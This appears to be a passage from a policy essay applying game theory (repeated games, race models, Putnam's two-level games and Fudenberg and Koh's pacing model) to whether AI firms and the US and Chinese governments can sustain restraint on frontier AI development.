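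Wang and Zudenkova point out that Pecorino assumes perfect monitoring, as does the formula above. Suppose instead that a round of cheating is detected with probability 1/n. If each payment returns 0.6 to every player, two players need a δ of at least 0.80 and ten need only 0.44, so the larger group still does better. If each payment returns 1.5 in total, split among all players, the threshold rises from 0.50 for two players to 0.94 for ten. Poor detection is much more damaging when each player's share of the benefits of restraint shrinks as the group grows.

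Small costs of taking part can also undermine cooperation. *Public good provision in a repeated game* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2007) added them to a model of firms that lobby together for a tariff, and cooperation broke down in large groups. In another version of the game, large groups could still cooperate despite the costs. AI developers would face such costs from inspections and paperwork, and the burden would be greatest for small firms that gain little from membership.

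A low threshold does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found that people cooperated less in larger groups even when the threshold stayed the same.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), the political scientist Duncan Snidal gave another reason why more players can help cooperation. States often care about gaining more than their rivals. This concern harms cooperation most when there are only two states, because any one partner's gain matters less when there are more states. Suppose a deal brings two states 3 each, and each values only its lead over the average of all other states. If no other states exist, the deal is worth nothing to either, because neither gets ahead. If there are eight others that gain nothing, each partner's nine rivals gain 3/9 on average, so the deal is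 worth 3 − 3/9, or about 2.7, to each partner.

Snidal's argument helps least when two states mainly compare themselves with each other, as the United States and China do today because they are so far ahead of other countries in AI. The argument would become more relevant if several other countries approached the frontier, but a bilateral limit on development would then cover less of the danger.

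### A race between many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of this problem for AI. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that its AI works and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

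A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If one team succeeds, it gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider a team that knows neither its own capability nor anyone else's. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the level of safety *s*, so the benefit is ε × se/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. The two are equal when

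**s = μ / (en)**

or 1 if that is smaller. An extra team leaves the benefit of cutting a corner unchanged but makes it less likely that the team will win and cause the disaster itself. Every team therefore takes more risk.

The next table gives the probability of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2. This value of μ means that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by abandoning safety altogether.

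| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

Extra teams do not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners on safety. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. At μ = 1, where capability matters less, it rises from 56 to 72 percent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

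The table also shows that the race is more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, which seems to contradict the case for better monitoring. This happens because each team chooses its safety level only once. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to take more risk, and the others have no later round in which to punish it. In a repeated game, they can use the same information to respond.

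Later models changed this. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2022 paper by Stafford and colleagues in which players can learn by waiting, and a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues on teams that are unsure of each other's abilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety work advances at a constant rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

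Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety work advances half as fast as a racing firm. Pacing together would then raise profits by 5 percent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms gain more from pacing together than from racing together if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5 percent a year. That does not settle what the firms will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing is. If firms can hide their newest systems until release, pacing becomes harder to sustain, just as it did when detection was slower in the basic game.

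The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how many could pace together. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two to five companies. In each round the companies divide a benefit of 4, with unsafe companies getting one and a half times the share of safe ones, and being safe costs a company 1. If all are safe, each company earns 1 in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. If all are unsafe, each earns 2 in a race of two and 0.8 in a race of five. The risk of unsafe development comes at the end, and only the winner bears it.

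### Which payoffs fit AI

Pham and colleagues focus mainly on dividing a market, while Fudenberg and Koh focus on a danger that all firms share. AI restraint involves both, and a calculation with invented numbers can combine them. Suppose *n* firms share a market that yields a profit of 1 per round, and each firm has a δ of 0.9. A firm that races alone takes the whole market. If any firm races, all the others start racing in the next round, and every round of racing carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that ends the market forever.

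If all hold back, each firm's profits add up to 10/n. A cheater gets 1 at once, but its later profits add up to only 4.3/n because the disaster may cut them short. With five firms, holding back is worth 2.00 and cheating 1.85, so the pact holds. With six, holding back is worth 1.67 and cheating 1.71, so the pact fails. The disaster would hurt every firm, but each counts only the loss of its own share of the market, which shrinks as more firms join.

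Suppose the disaster also does each player a harm that does not shrink as players are added, such as the deaths of its people. Let this harm be worth 2, or twice what the whole market earns in a round. A cheater then expects to lose about 1.05 from it over time, which is more than the 1 it gains at once, so the pact holds with any number of firms. Similarly, the threshold in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues levels off as the number of countries grows, because each would suffer the harm in full.

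Restraint on catastrophic risks is therefore more like a public good whose value to each player does not fall as others join, although one racer may be enough to destroy it. More players would add little to the temptation to race, but they would make the pact harder to monitor and more likely to break by accident. Ordinary commercial restraint, such as delaying a product to test it more thoroughly, is more like a cartel.

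People disagree about this because they disagree about the danger. Someone who expects most accidents to harm only the company responsible thinks a pact would bring little shared benefit but would do a lot to protect the firms in it. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government efforts to slow AI could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously puts the undiluted loss far above 2.

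How much a cheater could win is also unclear. Google and Moonshot kept selling their models while Anthropic led the rankings, which looks more like quantity competition than price competition. But a lead in self-improving AI might be worth far more than a few months of extra customers, and a cheater would need a greater fear of the consequences to give up a larger prize.

Whether more players make restraint fail may also depend on whether the players are firms or governments. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A government has more reason to count that harm because its own citizens would suffer it.

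## The view that domestic politics decides the outcome

A government may want restraint more than its firms do, but those firms still have to accept it, and so do the legislators and courts they can turn to. The standard account of this problem is *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), written to explain why one summit had gone unusually well.

At the 1978 Bonn summit of the main Western economies, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy by 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, and nothing in the agreement protected them if he broke his word. Yet the three governments kept almost every promise. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding.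 Neither the minority nor the foreign pressure would have been enough to change policy alone.

### Bargaining abroad and ratification at home

Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government must find a deal that both the foreign side and its own domestic players will accept. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and each side then decides at home whether to ratify it.

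Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs to take effect, whether or not it is a formal vote. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. By the same reasoning, an AI company that evades a limit has refused to ratify it. Domestic players can only accept or reject a deal, because any change they make reopens the talks abroad.

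A country's win-set is the set of all deals that would win enough support at home. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Putnam says that the size of a win-set depends on what domestic groups want and how much power they have, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiators' tactics.

The less a group would lose without a deal, the more deals it will reject. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets than small countries that depend on trade. Disagreement at home can enlarge a win-set. Suppose Americans are choosing between a cap on computing power, a testing rule and no deal, and are split as in an example Putnam gives with unnamed options: 45 percent would accept only the cap, 45 percent would accept only the testing rule, and 10 percent would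 accept either. Both options then beat no deal by 55 to 45. If 90 percent would accept only the cap, the testing rule would lose to no deal by 90 to 10, and the president would have one possible deal instead of two.

The most important institutional rule for an American treaty is that two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, which lets 34 senators block one. Courts can also be an obstacle. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* notes that recent Supreme Court decisions support treating code as protected speech, which would make limits on private AI harder to defend. A president could therefore agree to a limit in good faith and then have a court strike it down. Governments sometimes change the rules for approving agreements to make their promises more credible. After Congress refused to carry out part of an earlier trade deal, a 1974 law guaranteed that Congress would vote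 on the next one without amendments.

### A limit on a scale from 0 to 10

Let 0 mean no limit on AI development and 10 a full pause. Suppose Washington could win approval at home for any limit from 1 to 6, and Beijing for any limit from 4 to 9. Beijing's minimum is higher because a loose limit would let American firms extend their lead. The two governments can agree on any limit from 4 to 6. If they choose the midpoint, they settle on 5.

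Now an American firm persuades enough senators that any limit above 5 would be too strict. The next table shows what happens as its lobbying becomes more successful.

| American win-set | Chinese win-set | Possible deals | Deal if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 to 9 | None | None |

At first the smaller win-set helps Washington, which gets a looser limit because it can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything stricter. Thomas Schelling described this advantage of being unable to concede more in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Putnam's example is the Panama Canal talks, where the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty needed the support of 67 senators. But once the American maximum falls below 4, the win-sets no longer overlap and the talks fail.

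A negotiator who uses this tactic rarely knows exactly where the other side's win-set ends. If Washington thinks Beijing's minimum is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5, an American maximum of 5 always leaves room for a deal. A maximum of 4 leaves no room one time in four, and a maximum of 3 leaves none half the time. The tactic is therefore risky for a government that wants a deal. It is much less risky for a firm that would prefer no limit at all, because the firm gets either a looser limit or none.

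AI firms already use the rivalry with China in domestic debates. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI argued that rules made by individual US states could hurt American competitiveness and national security. Google asked for federal law to override such rules on frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A firm could use the same arguments against a treaty with Beijing, although none of these examples concerned one.

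Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He thinks this influence would make states more likely to refuse international verification. He considers it reversible, but thinks the development of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. On this view, a lobby that blocks a deal for a few years could do permanent damage even if it later loses power.

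### Side payments, foreign pressure and the president's veto

Negotiators can also enlarge a win-set by buying support. To get the Panama treaty through, Carter's White House offered undecided senators public works projects in their states. Putnam calls these inducements side payments, and they can also come from abroad. Their effect depends on whom they persuade. If 60 senators supported an AI treaty, a small Chinese concession on farm trade that won over the seven more it needed for ratification would help it more than a large concession to industries whose senators already supported it.

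A foreign concession can make a new domestic bargain possible. In Putnam's example, a majority opposes lifting oil price controls, but some of its members would switch sides in return for jobs in export industries. Those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, which no domestic politician can offer without an international deal.

Pressure from abroad sometimes changes opinions directly, which Putnam calls reverberation. At Bonn it helped the minorities that wanted the deal. One official in Japan's finance ministry, which had resisted, attributed the result to 70 percent foreign pressure and 30 percent internal politics. But Putnam expects pressure to cause a backlash more often when the public sees its source as an adversary. Washington and Beijing each see the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), which makes backlash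 a risk in AI talks. A Chinese demand to restrain Anthropic might well hurt American supporters of a deal, though a Chinese offer to restrain Moonshot might help them.

A national leader can also refuse an international deal that the country would accept. Putnam estimates that about 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, and the treaty failed.

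Some legislators have been keener on an AI agreement than Donald Trump. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged him to negotiate formal guardrails for frontier models with Xi Jinping, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Seventeen senators are far short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty, but their appeal shows that lobbying by AI firms is not the only pressure on the American win-set. Elections can also change the win-set. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported a month before the November midterms that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

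### Did the government cheat, or did it lose control of a firm?

In the basic repeated game, a government breaks a deal because it gains by doing so. Putnam calls this voluntary defection. In involuntary defection, a government wants to keep its promise but cannot get others at home to comply. For instance, Prime Minister Satō of Japan promised President Nixon a deal on textiles and then could not carry it out. The two kinds of defection can look the same from abroad, and a government that has cheated has an incentive to blame its domestic opponents.

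With AI, the other side may be inclined to assume the worst. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese firms' behaviour has also become a matter between governments. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that the United States accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

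A short calculation shows how much such misreadings can lower payoffs. As in the two-player game, each country gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both governments have a δ of 0.9 and never cheat on purpose, but in each round each has a 5 percent chance that one of its firms breaks the limit anyway, in which case the country gets the payoff for racing.

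If both governments could recognise these accidents and overlook them, the pact would be worth 29.5 to each country over time. If they treat every accident as cheating and respond with grim trigger, the pact is worth only 20.4. Racing from the start is worth 10, so the misreadings remove nearly half of the gain from cooperating.

They also make deliberate cheating more attractive, because a government gives up less by ending a pact that an accident will probably end soon anyway. The lowest δ that sustains the pact rises from 0.50 to 0.54, and it rises to 0.70 if each government loses control of a firm in 20 percent of rounds. That rate is plausible. A country with seven developers, as the United States has on Gul's map, would reach 19 percent if each developer had an independent 3 percent chance of breaking the limit in each round.

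The obvious remedy is to forgive some breaches. Suppose the failure rate is again 5 percent, and the pact survives a breach with a fixed probability and otherwise ends for good.

| Chance that the pact survives a breach | Value of complying | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 19.9 |
| 80% | 26.6 | 25.7 |
| 90% | 27.9 | 28.3 |

More forgiveness raises the value of the pact, but it raises the value of cheating faster. When forgiveness exceeds about 87 percent, a government does better by letting a firm race and then calling it an accident.

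Trade agreements handle the same problem with escape clauses. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that want to keep markets open but sometimes face a surge of demands for protection at home. Each may break the rules temporarily if it accepts a penalty, after which cooperation resumes. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time, and if it is too high, they abandon the agreement when the pressure is severe. In the AI example, the penalty could be a payment to the other country. It would have to be at least 2, a country's gain from racing alone, and no more than about 17.5, its loss if the pact ended. Within that range, the pact keeps its full value of 29.5.

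This works less well when nobody can undo the harm. China could compensate the United States for lost sales after a firm's breach, but no payment would bring back a model that had escaped human control. Perhaps for similar reasons, some arms control agreements have no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner give the American–Soviet SALT agreements as an example.

An escape clause is meant to relieve domestic political pressure, but it can also attract more of it. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies governments that know more about their own domestic pressures than their partners do, so a partner cannot just trust a government's claim that such pressure forced it to use the clause. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* (Buzard) finds that a traditional escape clause loses its usefulness if lobbies can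 exploit it for profit. Buzard thinks this may explain why the World Trade Organization ties such exceptions to measurable economic indicators. An AI agreement might likewise accept a firm's breach as an accident only if, for example, the government had inspected the firm beforehand and stopped the training run within a set number of days.

The other side could also punish the leader who broke an agreement rather than the whole country. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, propose refusing to cooperate with that leader and starting again with the next one. Voters then have a reason to remove the offender, and a leader who fears removal has a reason to comply. The method is much weaker where citizens cannot easily replace their leader, as in China. But the two governments could apply the same idea to firms. Washington could keep honouring the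 limit itself but cut Moonshot off from American customers until Beijing stopped the breach. Beijing would lose little by disciplining one company, so if it refused, Washington would learn something about Beijing's intentions.

### Why a leader might refuse a good deal

Governments sometimes turn down deals that they could deliver and that would benefit their country. Tsebelis (1990) argues in *Nested Games and Rationality* that such choices often look like mistakes because observers are watching only one of several games. In Finland's 1956 presidential election, the Socialists opposed Urho Kekkonen and could have defeated him by withdrawing their own candidate, which would have left Kekkonen facing the conservative incumbent. They didn't, and Kekkonen won by 151 electoral votes to 149. The Socialist leaders were also playing a game with their own party members, who would have wanted to know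 why they had withdrawn a successful candidate.

In a nested game like this, what happens in one arena changes the payoffs in another. Suppose pacing lowers a president's payoff by 1 in every round because AI firms and their investors support his opponents. His reward for joint pacing is then 2 instead of 3, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.50 to (5 − 2) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. If pacing lowers his payoff by 2, joint pacing brings him no more than joint racing, and no δ below 1 is high enough. Beijing would see the American government turn down a deal that would benefit both countries and might conclude that Washington wanted to dominate.

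Domestic politics can also make a deal easier to sustain. If voters' reward for restraint is worth 1 to the president in every round, his threshold falls to 0.25. Public opinion could therefore matter as much to a deal as anything the two governments offer each other. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats tried in September to keep Congress in session until it passed AI safeguards. But a leader whose own supporters oppose such limits gains little from pleasing the other party's voters.

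### Objections and replies

Most of Putnam's examples come from democracies, and China has no independent legislature that could reject a treaty, so critics can reasonably doubt that a theory of ratification explains much about Xi. Putnam replies that ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. In China, domestic negotiations would include the party leadership, the armed forces and the many agencies with a stake in AI, none of which yet has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

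Later research supports Putnam to some extent. *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that scholars underestimate how far domestic groups can hold autocrats to account. These groups can punish an autocrat for backing down in a crisis if, among other things, they are able and willing to act together. *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020) reviews evidence that democratic and autocratic leaders can often become similarly constrained at home, although democratic leaders generally start out more constrained. But much of this work concerns threats and crises, and it doesn't show how much say a company such as Moonshot has in Chinese policy. The Project Syndicate article suggests that it has little, because China's technology executives have had little public influence since the government's crackdown on the sector in 2021 and 2022.

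If so, Beijing has a wide win-set as far as its firms are concerned, which should make an agreement easier to reach. But Putnam points out that an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly claim that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. It would also struggle to convince anyone that a breach was involuntary. The more control Beijing appears to have over Moonshot, the more likely Washington is to see a breach by Moonshot as cheating by China.

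Chinese politics may also affect which deals are acceptable. *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021) argues that Communist Party rule conflicts with many liberal principles but could coexist with an order that respects each state's control over its own territory. A limit that each government enforced at home would fit such an order better than one that let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

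A second objection is that states can hold back without a treaty. Each could quietly slow its firms and watch whether the other did the same, and lobbies would have no vote to win. Secrecy can help. Putnam writes that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to exchange arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the talks collapsed once the public learned of them. A silent slowdown at Anthropic or OpenAI would still need the company's cooperation, which is ratification in Putnam's broad sense, and investors and staff would soon notice it. Without an agreed text, Beijing would also find it harder to tell whether a new American model broke the understanding or fell outside it.

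Finally, a security crisis might exclude domestic players and leave the decision to a few officials. The Project Syndicate article notes that the US government has broad authority over military AI and arguably over chip exports, while its powers over private uses are uncertain. Yet Putnam cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing that found top decision-makers divided in half of the crises it examined. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina negotiated several tentative agreements, but domestic politics in one capital or the other blocked each of them.

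The kind of crisis probably matters more than its severity. If a model escaped from its developer and caused serious damage, having no deal would become worse for both countries, and their win-sets would grow. A confrontation over Taiwan could have the opposite effect, because legislators who might have accepted a limit on AI would be afraid to weaken their own side. Each government would also struggle to predict the other's response. Putnam found that negotiators were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics even at the Bonn summit, which succeeded and where the main countries were allies.

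## The view that firms can restrain one another

Governments face these difficulties because they bargain on behalf of companies that they only partly control. The leading companies could also, in theory, slow their models' progress themselves at any time, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By Gul's count, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the frontier. A disaster at any of them could ruin all three, and none of them needs a treaty approved by 67 senators to delay a training run.

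Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took this view in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American firms all called for slower development. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), but wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. He added that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expects to raise capability significantly. That week he was also "confident" that the industry could police AI safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026).

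Anthropic's chief executive expects less from companies acting alone. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. ABC News reported that Altman called it a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

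Outside observers were more doubtful. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell that week. Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model later that month to find out when firms that care only about profit would slow down anyway.

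### Two firms and a safety line

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Two rules complete the model:

- The more capable firm alone sets the risk. Only while it is ahead of safety can disaster strike and end both firms' profits, at a rate of λ per unit of time, called the hazard.
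- A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Pacing here means advancing at speed *g*, exactly level with safety. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If its rival keeps racing, the firm loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because it no longer falls behind.

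When λ is the same at any distance ahead of safety, these two losses are also the boundaries in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or equal to either, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

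With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms can only race. Between 0.5 and 1 they can either race or pace, and above 1 they can only pace.

The next table shows why. Two firms start level with each other and with safety, and both discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. Each entry is the present value of a firm's future profits divided by its current profit per unit of time. This equals 1 / (discount rate + hazard − profit growth), so pacing together is worth 1 / (3 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.400.

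| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival keeps pacing | Pace while the rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.308 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.267 |
| 1.25 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.364 | 0.235 |

At a hazard of 0.25, both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing. Either firm can start the race, so no promise to pace would last.

At 0.75, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, which grim trigger solves. The rival sees the cheater speed up and responds at once, so the cheater gets 0.364 instead of 0.444 and would have done better to keep pacing. In the basic repeated game, cooperation depended on how patient the players were. With a constant hazard and an immediate response, patience does not affect the boundaries, because a cheater has no time to profit before the punishment starts.

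At a hazard of 1.25, a firm does worse by racing even if its rival never retaliates (0.364 instead of 0.400), so pacing does not depend on a threat of retaliation. A firm that slows down beside a racing rival gets only 0.235 (last column), because the rival immediately takes the lead and brings the risk back. But a firm that is already ahead can remove the risk by slowing down, at least until the other catches up. Above a hazard of 1, this is worth doing even against a rival that always races, so a strategy of always racing is no longer credible.

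The hazards of 0.5 and 1 are measured per unit of time, and the length of that unit depends on how fast joint racing raises profits. At the 10 percent a year in the earlier example, one unit is ten years, so the boundaries are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. If everything happened ten times as fast, one unit would be a year, and the boundaries would correspond to a 39 percent and a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Firms in a booming market therefore have to fear a much greater danger before they will hold back for the sake of profit.

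Firms give up less by pacing when safety work advances faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that grows in proportion to the distance between AI and safety. In that case, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as AI, so more safety research does not by itself guarantee that firms will pace.

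### Why slowing down alone fails

Between the two boundaries, a firm cannot get the better outcome just by going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is level with safety and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. The hazard grows with distance, and racing hurts profits as much as it would under a constant hazard of 0.9.

If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.3448. If it paces while the rival races, the rival gains half a unit of capability on it per unit of time and draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, having gained a short period of safety and lost its lead. In that case, pacing first is worth only 0.3396 to it.

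By the same formulas, the slowdown would have been worth 0.3699 if both firms had paced once they were level. The leader therefore risks losing 1.5 percent to gain 7 percent, and should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to join it. This is encouraging for people who think firms can restrain one another, because a leader may need only a little trust in its rival to slow down first. The trade-off is less favourable when the hazard is lower or the rival has already caught up. If the firms are level and one keeps racing, the other gains no safety by slowing down.

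Firms can also start a pause too late. A pause does not remove the danger from AI that is already ahead of safety, so the firms stay at risk until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 0.75, two evenly matched firms would pause only if that took no more than about 0.085 units of time, or ten months if a unit is ten years. Otherwise they would race, to earn what they can before a disaster.

### Models that rivals cannot see

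The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees everything its rival does. If a firm sees its rival's models only on release, after a fixed lag, pacing is harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a lead that the punishment doesn't erase. With α, β, *g* and the discount rate as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing still holds.

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time | If a unit is ten years | If a unit is one year |
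|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months | 1 month |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.7 years | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years | 7 months |

Pacing can survive any lag when the hazard is above 1, because it then needs no threat. But whenever there is a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of danger, by the looser standard that this part of the paper uses.

Speed matters more here than anywhere else in the model. A six-month lag would be harmless to slow-growing firms that face a hazard of 0.75, but it would ruin pacing between firms that develop ten times as fast. A company that tests an AI model privately for six months before releasing it may make its rivals unwilling to hold back, even if it gives them no reason to complain.

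Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy, since they could reveal a firm's progress before release. Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any promise to pace. The evaluators would check a company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. To support a pact, their findings must also reach the rival soon enough for it to respond, so a report of racing at Anthropic that reached only Anthropic's managers would not reassure OpenAI.

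Evaluators are particularly important when firms hold models back. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has paused some launches as a voluntary safety measure. This may protect the public from misuse, but outsiders then go longer without knowing how far Anthropic has got. The lag model also leaves out the risk from unreleased models. Amodei worries about AI that companies use internally to build the next generation, which could cause harm before any rival knew that it existed.

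### What a third firm would change

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so any conclusion about three is an inference. Because the most capable firm alone sets the risk, a third firm that raced past Anthropic and OpenAI would cancel the effect of their restraint, and they would only have lost profit.

While the third firm is behind, the others can still gain some time by slowing down. If the American leaders advanced at half speed and Moonshot, now about three months behind, advanced at full speed, Moonshot would catch up in about six months. The leaders could use those months for safety work, but after that their restraint would no longer reduce the danger unless Moonshot slowed down too.

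A third firm could also change the boundaries. If two rivals together take as much profit from a firm as one did before, the boundaries stay at 0.5 and 1. If each rival does the full damage (β = 1 for each), three firms that race together gain nothing, because the others' progress cancels the 2 that each firm earns from its own. The lower boundary then falls to 0, and the firms would prefer joint pacing at any level of risk. But the upper boundary remains at 1, so they could still be stuck in a race that profits none of them. More competition would in this case make a pact more attractive but no easier to reach, since each firm would have to trust two others.

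The firms would also have to agree on how dangerous AI is. In the model, both firms know the hazard and exactly how far AI is from being safe. Suppose that two of three firms put the hazard at 0.75 and the third puts it at 0.3, with the boundaries still at 0.5 and 1. The third firm prefers a race even if all three join it, so it races, and the other two then do better to race too. No instrument measures how far AI is from being safe, and companies that want to keep selling new models have a motive to believe the distance is small.

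Governments are also missing from the model. A fine for racing would reduce α, the profit a firm earns from its own progress. Cutting α from 2 to 1.5 would lower the boundaries to 0.25 and 0.75, so firms would pace at lower levels of danger than before. But ABC News reported that the White House had encouraged the competition because it did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to that rivalry between states, but they do not combine the two games.

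### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written policies show how far they trust one another. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sorted models by capability and set out the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before reaching that level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

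Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, it could no longer do research at the frontier, and the least careful developers would set the pace for everyone. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

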